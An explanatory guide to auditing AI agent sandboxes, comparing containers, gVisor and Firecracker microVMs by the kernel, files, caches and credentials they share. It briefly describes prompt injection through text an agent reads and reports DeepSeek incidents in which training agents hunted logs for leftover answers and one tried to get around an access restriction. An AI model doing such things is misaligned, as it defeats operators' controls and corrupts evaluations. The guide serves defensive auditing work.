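# Auditing the isolation of AI agent sandboxes by the resources they share

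## Sandboxes, shared resources and the two measures of isolation

An AI agent sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent's commands run. It is meant to keep those commands away from the developer's other files, the passwords on the machine and the work of other agents on the same hardware. Course notes from Rutgers describe containment as limiting the impact of a compromise rather than preventing one. How well a sandbox contains an agent depends on what it shares with the host (the machine and operating system on which sandboxes run) and with other sandboxes, because one program can affect another only through something both can reach.

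In an invented example, a coding agent has edited a project and now has to run the project's tests. It runs them in a container, a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system but uses the host's kernel. The developer has mounted the project folder into the container, so the tests work on the real files. The container also reads and writes a package cache, a directory of downloaded libraries that containers for other projects also use. This example has the three kinds of sharing that matter most. If a test deletes the wrong directory, the developer loses the original. If a library in the cache changes, the next project's tests load the changed version. A fault in the kernel can affect everything on the machine. The kernel, the folder and the cache are all shared resources, which are things that a sandbox and another party can both read, write or use up.

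### How a command gets into the sandbox

A language model only produces output, mostly text. A program around it, usually called the harness, acts on some of that output. The harness sends the model the task and the conversation so far. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a shell command or editing a file. The harness carries out the action, appends the result, such as printed text or an error message, to the conversation, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

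An agent generates its commands during the run, and each one can depend on what earlier commands returned. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists what ends up running on developers' machines as a result: model-generated shell commands, scripts fetched during the run, and plugins of unknown origin. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) points out that an agent may also need to install a compiler or repair a project's dependencies. In an ordinary user account, it would do so with access to all of that account's files and open sessions.

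The harness determines how much of its environment a tool call can reach, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats as one of the harness's main functions. Whether the harness itself runs inside the sandbox also matters. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts two agent systems on this point. IronClaw uses a restricted runtime for individual tools that it calls directly, but not for those it reaches through a separate tool server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which closes most such gaps. An auditor who checks only the sandbox around the shell command can miss a helper program running outside it with full access.

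### The Linux features behind a container

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and isolates programs from each other. A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel, but it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, send data over a network or start another program.

Containers rest on a handful of Linux kernel features, which a runtime such as runc (Docker's default, according to *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024)) combines:

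- A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. There are separate kinds for process numbers, the network, mounted file systems, user and group identities, communication between processes, and the machine's name.
- A control group limits and counts the memory, processor time and other resources that a group of processes uses.
- A seccomp filter limits which system calls a process may make, and with which arguments.

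In the example, a mount namespace hides everything in the developer's home directory except the project folder, a control group might cap the tests at one gigabyte of memory, and a seccomp filter would block system calls the tests don't need.

In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), who built Amazon's microVM system, judge that the filter provides the most important security boundary of these features. It is also hard to configure. They note that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while earlier researchers found that a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224. A filter for one known service can allow a number near 15, but an agent that may install a compiler one day and run a database the next needs a number near 224, and the filter then blocks rather little. An auditor also cannot assume that a filter is present. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik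 and Lokhmakov (2026) checked the default installation of Daytona, a sandbox product built on runc, and found no filter on any thread of the container's initial process.

The kernel that enforces all these features is the same kernel that the sandboxed program calls, and good configuration cannot change that. Red Hat (2026) notes that the file rules, seccomp and network proxy in its own layered design for agents all rely on the kernel being trustworthy. Namespaces give each container a separate view of the system, but one kernel holds the records behind those views. *CAP-VMs* (2022) warns that a program which gains the kernel's privileges from inside one container may compromise all the containers.

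### One file write in three kinds of sandbox

Suppose a test saves its results to a file in the project folder. Which code handles that write, and what does the sandbox still share with others afterwards?

**In a runc container**, the system call goes straight to the host kernel. The kernel checks it against the seccomp filter, if there is one, copies the bytes into the page cache (memory in which the kernel keeps file contents) and writes them to disk later. The container shares every part of that path: the kernel's code, the page cache, the file system and the disk. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) traced the locks that the Linux kernel takes when two copies of a workload run side by side. A lock makes one process wait while another changes a piece of data, so a lock that both copies take marks something they share. The shared items that turned up repeatedly included the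 file system's journal, the log used to recover the file system after a crash. Each volume has a single journal, so two containers contend for it even when they write to different files.

**In gVisor**, a user-space kernel developed by Google, a program called the Sentry handles the write. The Sentry reimplements the Linux system call interface in Go and runs on the host as an ordinary program under a strict system call filter. In the default mode, the host kernel traps the test's system call and passes control to gVisor. The Sentry can complete some requests itself. For example, when a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and gVisor's developers stress that the host kernel never has to supply it.

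A file write often goes further, and how far depends on the folder. gVisor's *Filesystem* page gives the defaults. Changes to the container's root file system go to an overlay, a writable layer that leaves the original image untouched and keeps its data in a file on the host. The mounted project folder has no overlay by default. A companion process called the Gofer opens the folder and passes the Sentry a handle to it, and the Sentry then makes file system calls directly to the host kernel. If an operator turns off this arrangement, called directfs, every file operation goes through the Gofer and the Sentry runs under a stricter filter, which is somewhat slower. Older descriptions in which the Gofer handles all file access therefore do not match a default installation.

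Either way, the bytes end up in the host's page cache and file system. Sandboxes can also read the same host files, because gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of them. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) notes that sandboxes started from one image may use the same underlying image files. A gVisor sandbox can hold several containers but has only one Sentry, so those containers share it too.

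**In a Firecracker microVM**, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, this guest kernel does everything that the host kernel did for the container. It has its own page cache, file system and journal, and at this stage the data may not have left the guest. To send the data to what it treats as a disk, the guest kernel places requests in a queue in memory that it shares with the Firecracker process on the host. Firecracker takes them out and performs ordinary file operations on a disk image, according to a walk-through by Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents. Agache and colleagues left the handling of those file operations to the host kernel, along with processor scheduling and memory management, because those parts of Linux had taken decades to get right.

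The host's journal is therefore still shared at the last step. Anjali and Swift observed Firecracker contending for it, although their overview table marks Firecracker's file system as "isolated". The label is fair for most operations, which stay inside the guest, but an auditor who copied it into an inventory would leave out the journal. The project folder can no longer be mounted from the host, because Firecracker's developers removed the file-sharing protocol that was in the code they started from. Firecracker emulates disks, network cards and a serial console, so the project has to enter as a disk or over the network. The tests then work on a copy, and the results have to be copied back to the host.

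| | Container (runc) | User-space kernel (gVisor) | MicroVM (Firecracker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that answers the test's write | Host kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
| Code that passes the data to the host | None needed | Sentry, or the Gofer with directfs off | Firecracker process |
| What the host kernel receives | The test's own system call | The Sentry's or Gofer's file operations | File operations on a disk image |
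| Still shared after the write | Kernel code and records, page cache, journal, mounted folder, disk | Host kernel through fewer calls, page cache, journal, mounted folder, disk | Host kernel through fewer calls, journal, disk |

An auditor can quickly tell which column applies by checking the kernel version from inside the sandbox. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov did this, Daytona's container returned the host's exact version string, gVisor returned an invented one ending in "gvisor", and each microVM product returned the version of its own guest kernel. Product names are a less reliable guide because some products offer more than one kind of sandbox.

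### Isolation as non-interference

The strict standard for isolation is non-interference, which means that one party's actions make no difference to what another party observes. Sandbox B interferes with sandbox A if changing only B's actions between two runs of A changes what A can read, the state of A's files, or how long A's work takes. Interference has a direction, so A may be highly exposed to B while B is well protected from A.

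Audits need to distinguish three kinds of isolation failure. In disclosure, what the sandbox can observe depends on somebody else's data or activity. In unauthorised change, the sandbox's actions alter somebody else's data. In denial of service, they leave somebody else with too little memory, disk or processor time to work. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate the last two with a machine that grades students' programs. One submission rewrites the tests so that it passes, and another keeps starting processes until the other grading jobs run short of resources. The slides apply the same reasoning to an agent that runs the build or tests of an unfamiliar repository. They explain that mounts and network access determine confidentiality and integrity, while resource limits determine availability, so a memory cap does not protect a password file that the tests can read.

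No two sandboxes on one machine meet the strict standard, because they share at least the hardware. Anjali and Swift therefore use it as a yardstick and ask how much one particular workload disturbs another. Two programs that only compute, and make no system calls, may be perfectly isolated as ordinary processes, while two that create thousands of files are not, even in containers. Anjali and Swift also distinguish running out of a resource from waiting for access to the same object. Control groups help with the first but do not remove the second, so containers that each stay within their limits still contend for the journal.

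Their method assumes that sharing something read-only causes no interference. This is reasonable for data that nobody changes and for the delays that locks cause, but not for disclosure. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, image files that several sandboxes share expose timing differences that let one sandbox learn about another's activity. Being read-only is therefore not a sufficient reason to remove a resource from the list.

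### The trusted computing base and the impact boundary

Agache and colleagues set a numerical goal for overhead in Amazon's function-hosting service, initially 10% of memory and processor time, but their goal for isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative". Two measures make isolation more definite.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated isolation property. The term comes from the evaluation of military and government computers. The US Department of Defense's criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, graded systems by the protection their TCB gave and, for the higher grades, required a TCB small enough to analyse and test. "Trusted" here means relied upon, so a component can be in the TCB and still be full of bugs.

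A TCB depends on the security property being claimed, so that property must be stated first. Nagashima lists the TCB for the claim that an agent in a virtual machine cannot reach the host: the user, the physical machine, its firmware, the host kernel, the virtualisation software and the administration tools. The list excludes the guest kernel because the design assumes that the agent may already control the guest. If two agents share that virtual machine and the claim is that neither can read the other's files, the guest kernel is in the TCB, even though the software is the same.

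Nabla Containers' *Refining the Isolation Metric* (2018) argues that size matters and states its assumptions openly. A thinner interface is presumably easier to guard, and simpler functions need less code to implement them, which leaves less room for a bug that breaks isolation. Both steps are plausible, but neither is guaranteed to hold, and measuring the code requires care in deciding what to count.

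The impact boundary is the set of parties and assets that can be affected when a shared resource is misused or its protection fails. Engineers more often speak of the "blast radius", which AI Engineer defines as the assets and operations within reach if the workload behaves unexpectedly or maliciously. The definition of the impact boundary includes misuse because much harm occurs without any protection failing. For example, a test can delete the mounted project folder using a permission the developer granted, even if the TCB works perfectly. The boundary also extends past the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes a sandbox's channel to its host from its channel to the network, because a sandbox that fully protects the host can still send the project's code to a stranger.

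An audit needs both the TCB and the impact boundary because the two measures can rank the same systems differently. Suppose that a 500-line program decides which libraries enter the package cache in the opening example. This part of the TCB is small enough to read in an afternoon, but every sandbox on the host installs from the cache, so one mistake could put an altered library into every project. Now suppose that a spare computer runs a single virtual machine under QEMU, a virtual machine monitor of more than 1.4 million lines. The computer holds no credentials, has no network connection and runs nothing else. A flaw in QEMU is far more likely than one in the cache program, but it would only give the agent an empty machine. An auditor who considered only the TCB would rank the cache as safer, while one who considered only the impact boundary would know that the cache matters more but not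 how much code has to be correct to protect it.

### The order of the audit

An audit takes the steps in this order, because each needs the result of the one before:

1. Know the workload. Isolation depends on what the sandboxes do, and a test suite that writes files all day exercises different parts of the host from a program that only computes.
2. List every shared resource, including those that nobody chose to share, such as the journal.
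3. Measure the TCB for each property that the operator claims, starting from a written statement of the property.
4. Draw the impact boundary of each resource on the list, for permitted misuse as well as for failed protection.
5. Measure interference between running sandboxes, since a list shows what could carry an effect but not how large the effect is.
6. Reach a verdict on the stated properties, for the stated workload. A sandbox can pass for one team's test runs and fail for a service that runs strangers' code.

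## Identify what agent workloads do differently from ordinary services

An ordinary service, such as a web shop's payment program, runs code that its owner reviewed before release. The owner can say in advance which files it opens, which machines it contacts and roughly how much memory it needs. An operator uses this information to write the sandbox's rules, and an auditor can check the rules against the code.

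The auditor has much less information about what an agent will run. Suppose the coding agent from the opening example has to make a failing test pass. It reads the test, finds that a library is out of date, downloads a newer version, writes a short script to see what the new version returns, and runs the tests again. Nobody reviewed the new library or the script, and neither was on the machine when the task began. The library also stays installed, so every later tool call runs in an environment that earlier ones have changed.

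Text that the agent reads can change what it does next. A web page, a bug report or the output of a tool may contain a hidden instruction, and the model may produce tool calls that follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Wang and Zheng point out that the danger arises when the same agent can read private data, send data out and take in content from strangers. An agent that reads a stranger's bug report, fixes the bug in a private project and downloads packages to do so meets all three conditions. A single sandbox often can't remove one of them without stopping the work. Wang and Zheng therefore built their tool, Sandlock, to split a task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads strangers' content has no network access.

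### What coding agents use while they work

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing resources coding agents use during a task. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software engineering tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark. They did 111 runs with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor, and 33 runs on a subset of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic hosts. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on one machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They recorded memory and processor use once a second.

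A run took 5.8 minutes on average with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM. The model's own work took 40–45% of that time, starting the container and the agent took 31–48%, and tool calls took the rest. Most tool time went on shell commands. Running tests took 73% of shell time with Haiku and 45% with GLM, and package installation took about 10%. GLM spent another 27% on short pieces of Python, presumably written during the run, so about 37% of its shell time involved newly installed or newly written code.

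The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Tests and installations raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the peaks usually passed within a second or two. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. The tool's name was a poor predictor of memory use. Git commands and test suites both run through the shell tool, but Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, while test runs with Haiku reached 518 MB at the 95th percentile.

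Agents also repeated commands, which let memory build up. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one run 56 times. These repeats left up to 502 MB of memory unreleased.

Zheng and colleagues also ran one task three times without changing anything. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, a 1.8-fold spread. More important for an audit, they differed in strategy, in the code changes produced and in the number of files touched.

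*AgentCgroup* compares these figures with those for three older kinds of cloud work. A serverless platform runs small functions on request, a microservice is one small part of a larger application, and a batch job processes a set of data and ends. An image is the package of files that a container starts from.

| | Serverless functions | Microservices | Batch jobs | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
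| Duration | 0.1–2 seconds | Long-running | Minutes to hours | 5–11 minutes |
| Image size | About 50 MB | 100 MB–1 GB | 1–10 GB | 2.9–17.3 GB, median 3.5 GB |
| Memory | 128–512 MB | Steady, about 1 GB | Grows with the data | 185 MB idle, peaks of 2–4 GB |
| Peak memory relative to average | About 1.5 times | 2–3 times | About equal | Up to 15.4 times |
| Where state lives | Nowhere | Outside the service | In the job | In the running process |
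| Cost of stopping it | A retry | A move to another machine | Lost progress | Loss of the model's whole context |

Zheng and colleagues measured only the last column of the table and took the others from studies published between 2015 and 2020, which used other machines and had other purposes. The memory ratio also compares one extreme agent task with typical values for everything else. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across three benchmarks, peak memory in coding containers was two to four times the average, which overlaps with the range for microservices. An operator who sets a memory limit still has to plan for the extreme task, but the typical agent is less unusual than the table's figure of 15.4 suggests.

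Where the agent program runs also affects the measured footprint. Choi and colleagues ran the program in a separate container and measured only the container that held the shell. Their coding containers averaged between 2 and 73 MB, well below the 185 MB that Claude Code alone occupied in *AgentCgroup*. Two operators can therefore report very different footprints for similar work.

*AgentCgroup* measured one agent program on one benchmark and one machine. It sampled once a second, which is coarse for bursts that last one or two seconds, so real peaks may have been higher. The 1.8-fold spread is in time, not memory, and comes from three runs of a single task. The qualitative findings matter most for isolation. Agents spend their tool time running code that nobody reviewed, and the same request can lead to different commands.

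### Sandboxes at the scale of model training

A developer's laptop runs a few sandboxes, but companies that train agents run far more, because the model must attempt many tasks in working environments before a program can score the attempts. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses for this. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines, starts about 3 million sandboxes a day and runs up to 380,000 at once. A single job may request 32,000 sandboxes.

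Most of these sandboxes sit idle while the model generates its next output. About 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor time they requested, on average, so DeepSeek can pack up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs onto one machine. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes and the median microVM 15.5, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Each keeps its files, installed packages and memory throughout, so the machine runs short of memory long before it runs short of processor time.

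That shortage leads to sharing. Each microVM normally has its own page cache, so a hundred microVMs that read the same file may hold a hundred copies. DeepSeek instead maps the read-only base image and tools into each microVM directly from the host's memory, so that all the microVMs on the machine use one copy. In a test, this cut the host's peak memory use by 40.2%. An auditor who relied on the word "microVM" would miss this shared page cache. Relying on the word "container" could lead an auditor to overestimate what is shared, because DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, where each shares a kernel with its neighbours in the same virtual machine but not with the physical host.

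Huang and colleagues list untrustworthy execution among the defining properties of agent workloads. In their examples, some agents searched the platform's log files and internal communication channels for answers left over from earlier steps. After the engineers restricted access to those files, one agent tried to get around the restriction, which damaged the file system's own records and forced it to shut down.

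Other failures came from ordinary commands. One agent searched for some text in every file it could reach, including special files that report the kernel's state, and reading one triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another ran a command with endless output, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of it. In a security exercise, an agent ran commands in its own container that were meant for a separate target machine, and crashed the kernel its container was running on.

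DeepSeek's engineers report these cases from their own platform and do not say how often they happened. Training rewards a passing result, so agents in training may look for stray answers more than an agent on a developer's machine would. The accidental crashes do not depend on that incentive, and any agent with a shell could cause one.

### Containers that serve more than one task

Giving each task its own container is common for coding agents but not for every agent tool. Choi and colleagues compared coding with answering questions from a stored document collection and with searching the web. In their set-up, each coding request had a container with its own files and processes. All the document requests went to one shared container, and so did all the web requests.

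Memory use is a good reason to share tool containers between users. The container that searched the documents kept an index of them in memory and used up to 98 GB on average. The test machine had 216 GB, so it could have held two copies at most. The shared containers used more memory as the request rate rose, because they also held intermediate state for each request in progress. One container therefore holds data from several users at once, and a fault in the tool could return one user's data to another. An agent may have a private sandbox for its shell and still send its queries to a search tool that everybody uses, so an auditor has to trace each tool separately.

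Tasks can also share a container one after another. DeepSeek runs short, self-contained jobs in containers that it creates beforehand and reuses. The platform cleans up after each job, but Huang and colleagues describe this cleanup only as "best-effort", and the next job may be able to read or run any file that remains. For any pool of ready-made sandboxes, the auditor should find out whether and how each sandbox is cleaned between users, then test this by leaving a harmless marker file and looking for it in the next job.

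### What agent frameworks provide by default

Many agents run with much less isolation than DeepSeek's. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. It found that 17% ran commands directly on the host with no isolation, 45% used a separate process, 31% used containers, and 7% used WebAssembly, a format for running programs with tightly limited abilities.

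A separate process is a weak barrier. It keeps a crashing command from also crashing the agent program, but unless something else restricts the process, it can read every file the user can. According to Wei, 62% of the projects offer no more isolation than this. An auditor may therefore find that the first shared resource to list is the developer's whole account.

The percentages are approximate. AI agents helped to read the source code, and human researchers rechecked 15 of the 70 projects, where they initially agreed on 94% of the entries. The survey counts projects, not users, so a weekend experiment counts as much as a widely used product. Its four levels also do not cover microVMs or user-space kernels. The survey reports that 89% of projects have both container isolation and a structured safety policy, which cannot be right as printed because only 31% have container isolation at all.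 Even sizeable errors would not change the broad finding that only a minority of projects use containers, but the difference between 45% and 31% is too uncertain to support much.

### Whether agents are a new kind of workload

Operators have long isolated unknown code, so the fact that agents run it does not by itself show that they need a new kind of isolation. A build server compiles and tests every proposed change to a project, and in a public project a stranger can propose a change that alters the test script. A serverless platform runs whatever functions its customers upload, and Amazon built Firecracker for that purpose. A hosted notebook is a web page where users type and run code piece by piece. They install packages, keep their data in memory between steps and sometimes use far more memory than expected.

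Huang and colleagues contrast their long-lived sandboxes, which draw on a vast collection of images, with serverless functions, which are short-lived, keep no state and reuse a small set of images. In one week the containers on their platform used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task-specific sets of files, and within a job the median image served only three containers. These differences from serverless platforms are real, but it is much less clear that they separate agents from build servers, which also handle many projects with different dependencies, or from notebooks, which also stay open for hours.

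So unreviewed code, package installation, retained state and uneven memory use all have precedents. Agents combine them more often, but that is a difference of degree. Two other differences distinguish agent workloads more clearly.

One difference is who chooses the next command. On a build server, a script fixes the commands before the job starts, and a reviewer can read the script. In a notebook, a person types them. An agent's commands come from a model whose input includes text written by strangers. A hostile document endangers a conventional program mainly if the program has a bug. An agent can follow an instruction in the document even when every component works as designed, so there may be no flaw to patch.

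The other difference is how agents respond to a refusal. A build script usually stops when it gets a "permission denied" message, but an agent's model may produce a different command for the same purpose, as happened at DeepSeek. Security engineers know this behaviour from human intruders, but it is unusual to expect it from a workload that the owner started deliberately and wants to succeed.

None of these studies ran agents beside build jobs or notebooks to compare them, so this argument rests on how the systems work. It suggests that an auditor can reuse existing isolation technology but needs to recheck the assumptions operators made when they configured it.

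### What this changes in the audit

One such assumption is that past behaviour predicts the next run. Operators sometimes build a seccomp filter by recording the system calls that a service makes and allowing only those. This suits a service whose code stays the same between releases, but an agent's next run may need calls that no earlier run made. The three runs that Zheng and colleagues compared differed from one another, which is a reason to distrust such a list, but they did not record system calls, so we cannot tell from their results how incomplete it would be.

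An auditor can test the list by recording the system calls of, say, fifty runs, building the filter from forty of them, and counting the calls in the other ten that the filter would have blocked. If there are many, the filter will interrupt legitimate work, and the operator may well switch it off. The test should include every model in use, because changing the model can change which shared resources an agent reaches, even in the same sandbox. On the same tasks in *AgentCgroup*, Haiku handed work to helper agents and searched the web, while GLM did almost everything through local shell commands. Passing the test shows only that the filter suits normal work, since the fifty runs may not resemble one in which the agent follows a hidden instruction.

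Wang and Zheng instead propose tightening the rules while the agent works. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards often does not, so the harness can cut off the network when the test program starts. They warn that a command's name is only a signal of what it is, because hostile code can use another name. An auditor should therefore check which restrictions the kernel enforces after the rules tighten, and should not count the name check itself as protection.

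Agent sandboxes also need to be isolated from each other when they have the same owner. An operator of ordinary services can often draw the main boundary around each customer, since all the copies of one customer's service run the same code. But one developer may have an agent sandbox that holds a client's private code and another that runs a package from a stranger. DeepSeek owns every sandbox on its platform and still has to separate them, because a crashed kernel stops other tasks and a leaked answer invalidates a test. It also lets agents prepare environments that later agents start from. To keep answers from leaking through these environments, its engineers give the two groups of agents separate accounts and delete leftovers before saving an environment. An audit should therefore define isolation between tasks, for example "no task can read another task's files", even where one person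 owns both.

A serverless platform can discard a suspicious function and retry it. Discarding an agent loses its work so far, so operators prefer to pause it, which creates more shared resources. When DeepSeek pauses a microVM, it saves the microVM's memory in a snapshot and ends the running process. The snapshot includes any password in that memory, so the auditor needs to know where snapshots go, who can read them and when the operator deletes them.

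Operators also have a reason to share when images are large. DeepSeek's engineers compared two ways of supplying the same project files and tools to a set of sandboxes. The tasks took 79 minutes when each sandbox unpacked its own copy and 45 minutes when the sandboxes used shared read-only layers. An auditor who recommends a private copy for every sandbox should therefore expect operators to resist. The shared layers still belong on the list of resources, even though they are read-only.

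Auditors can easily overlook the agent program itself. Zheng and colleagues mounted a host directory containing Claude Code and its dependencies into every container to avoid installing them each time. If an operator does the same, every agent on the machine shares that directory, and an agent whose sandbox can write to it can alter the program that runs all the others. The auditor should list the directory separately from the image, find out who can update it, and check that an attempt to create a file in it from inside a sandbox fails.

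## List every resource the sandbox shares

The auditor should go through the machine layer by layer, because a list of only what the operator remembers sharing will leave out things like the agent program's directory and the file system's journal.

### The parties, the assets and the claim

Before looking at the machine, the auditor writes down who could affect whom and what each could lose. In the opening example, the parties are the developer, the test container, the containers of other projects, and the companies whose online services those containers use. They could lose source code, passwords, test results and working time on the machine.

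The auditor then writes the isolation claim as a sentence that a test could show to be false, such as "No container can change a file that another project's tests load." "The sandbox is secure" is too vague to test. In this sandbox, the shared package cache makes the specific claim false, and the auditor can see this before running any tests.

The claim also limits which published measurements are relevant. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume a single operator running untrusted code on a trusted machine. They exclude attacks between customers, leaks through processor timing, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. Their results therefore bear on what a sandbox can learn about its host, but they can't show that two customers' sandboxes are isolated from each other.

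### The layers to go through

| Layer | What to look for | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, memory, disks, graphics processors | Host's device list, virtual machine settings |
| Kernel and its global data | Kernel version, total memory, load, journal | The same query inside and outside |
| Devices | Entries under /dev that a sandboxed program can open | A list made inside the sandbox |
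| Files and mounts | Project folder, agent program, shared settings | Mount list of the running sandbox |
| Image layers and caches | Base images, package cache, page cache | Storage settings on the host |
| Network | Other sandboxes, host services, proxies, name servers | Network rules, then test connections |
| Control sockets | Connections to Docker or to a key-holding program | Mount list, environment variables |
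| Host-side tool servers | Search tools, databases, local helper programs | Harness configuration |
| Credentials | Keys in files, in variables or added by a proxy | Names of variables and files, proxy settings |
| State from earlier runs | Leftover files, snapshots, attached disks | A marker file left by one run and sought in the next |

Some hosts share memory unnecessarily. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can keep a single copy of memory pages that are identical across those machines. In a bachelor's thesis, Bezsmertnyi showed that when this feature is on, a program in a Docker container can identify the system and extract some sensitive information. This is a hypervisor setting, so an auditor who reads only the container's configuration won't find it.

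Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that an ordinary program inside arrakis, a microVM product, could open /dev/kvm, the device through which Linux runs virtual machines. Three harmless queries to the device returned real results, though they didn't try to start a virtual machine with it. The device needs its own row because an auditor would not expect to find it inside a sandbox.

A control socket is a connection point through which a program sends commands to a service. Docker's *Isolation layers*, part of the documentation for its agent sandboxes, warns that mounting the host's Docker socket into a container gives the agent full access to the user's environment. The socket takes up one line on a mount list and looks the same as an entry for any other file.

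Credentials matter most where agents run automatically. Microsoft (2026) describes a pattern, common to several vendors' tools, in which a GitHub event such as a new comment starts an agent in a build job. The agent's prompt contains text that outsiders wrote, and the job gives the agent access to secrets, repository data and tools such as a shell. The auditor should list each secret by name, with its permissions and who or what else uses it, but never copy its value into the inventory.

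### Who can read, write or exhaust each item

Each row of the inventory records who can read the resource, who can change it, who can use it up, and how the auditor knows. Part of the inventory for the opening example might look like this:

| Shared resource | Read | Write | Exhaust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Developer, test container | Developer, test container | Either can fill the disk | A marker file written inside appeared on the host |
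| Package cache | Every container that mounts it | Every container that mounts it | Any of them can fill it | A marker from one container appeared in another |
| Host's total memory, as a figure | Every container | Nobody | Does not apply | Same value inside and outside |
| File-system journal | Host kernel | Host kernel, for any container that writes files | Any container, by writing heavily | Both folders are on one volume; delay not measured |
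| Key to a private package registry | Test container | Registry's administrator | Any user of the key can use up its quota | Variable present inside; permissions not checked |

The inventory needs a separate column for exhaustion because containers can exhaust a resource they can't open, such as the journal. With only "read" and "write" columns, the journal would appear safe.

The evidence entry should give the date, product version, query and raw answer. It should also distinguish what the auditor observed from what the auditor expected based on a configuration file or product page. In the last row, the auditor has seen that the key is present but doesn't yet know what it gives access to.

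### Reading the configuration from outside

The auditor can fill in these rows from the host by reading the runtime's settings, the running sandbox's mounts and its network rules. Linux also gives every namespace an identifier, so a container shares the host's network if their network namespaces have the same identifier. The running process is a better source for this information than the file that started it, because somebody may have edited the file since.

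Only this method finds some kinds of sharing. A program in one container sees a folder called "cache" but can't tell that forty other containers mount the same folder. The host's mount lists show this. Source code can help too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov read the code of Daytona, whose container had no seccomp filter, and found that Daytona always starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter. The operator has no option to change the mode.

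However, many operators have only a product page to work from. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, often complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Even good documentation describes what the developers intended, and the installed version may behave differently.

### Comparing the answers inside and outside

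The other way is to run the same query on the host and in the sandbox. This is convenient on Linux because the kernel exposes much of its data as files under /proc and /sys. The kernel generates the contents of these files each time a program reads them, so the contents can show which kernel produced them and whether they are specific to the sandbox.

For example, the first line of /proc/meminfo gives total memory. Suppose the host has 64 GiB and the test container is limited to 1 GiB.

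1. The auditor reads the line on the host and gets a figure close to 64 GiB.
2. The auditor reads it in the container and gets the same figure. The kernel fills in this file from its global records, without applying the container's control group.
3. The auditor raises the container's limit to 2 GiB and reads the line again. The figure has not moved, so it describes the host. In a microVM, the figure would follow the amount of memory the operator assigned.
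4. The auditor reads the limit in the control group's own settings, because /proc/meminfo can't show whether a limit exists.

The inventory now has a row for a fact about the host that the container can read but not change. The steps do not show that the container can use 64 GiB, and an auditor who concluded that it can would wrongly report a missing limit.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements follow this pattern. The Daytona container and gVisor both returned the host's full 64 GiB of memory. The microVM products returned the amounts given to their guest kernels: 493,572 kB in e2b, which runs Firecracker, 528,972 kB in microsandbox and 19,264,892 kB in arrakis. MicroVMs can share some memory, as DeepSeek's do, so these figures don't prove that each microVM's memory is separate.

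In *ContainerLeaks*, Gao, Gu and colleagues automated the comparison for Docker and for LXC, an older container system. Their tool read every file under /proc and /sys, both in an unprivileged container and on the host, and compared the files that had the same path. The resulting list had 21 entries, including the loaded kernel modules, the system's load and hardware information. In November 2016 they looked for the same entries on five commercial container services and found most of them. Auditors of a hosted product, who can't query the host, can use the same approach by building the list on a machine they control and then checking it from inside the service.

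They also read the kernel's code to find out why the files exposed host data. Some parts of the kernel, such as the counter for the processor's energy use, had no namespace. In other cases, a namespace existed but the code didn't use it. For example, a file of network priorities listed every network interface on the host even though the container had its own network namespace.

They found that containers could not write to the kernel's list of timers, but a program in a container could start a timer. The program's name then appeared in the list, where other containers could read it. When filling in the "write" column for a read-only file, the auditor should therefore also check whether a sandbox's ordinary activity changes the file's contents.

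These results come from Linux 4.7, so the list is too old to copy into a current audit, but the general problem remains. *Exploiting and Mitigating Information Leakage at the Container-Kernel Interface* (Dipta, Marin and colleagues, 2025, manuscript under review) reports new leaks that persist even in hardened container configurations.

### The 28-probe test

Andronchik and Lokhmakov applied the comparison to five products on one physical server, each with its default settings. For each product, they used 28 queries, or probes, about the processor, memory, kernel, disks, network, host name and hardware identity. All 140 probes ran within 401 milliseconds to minimize changes in the host between them.

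| Product | Kind of sandbox | Exposed host details | Answer differed from host's | Inconclusive | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 0 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 0 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 21 | 1 | 4 |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 10 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

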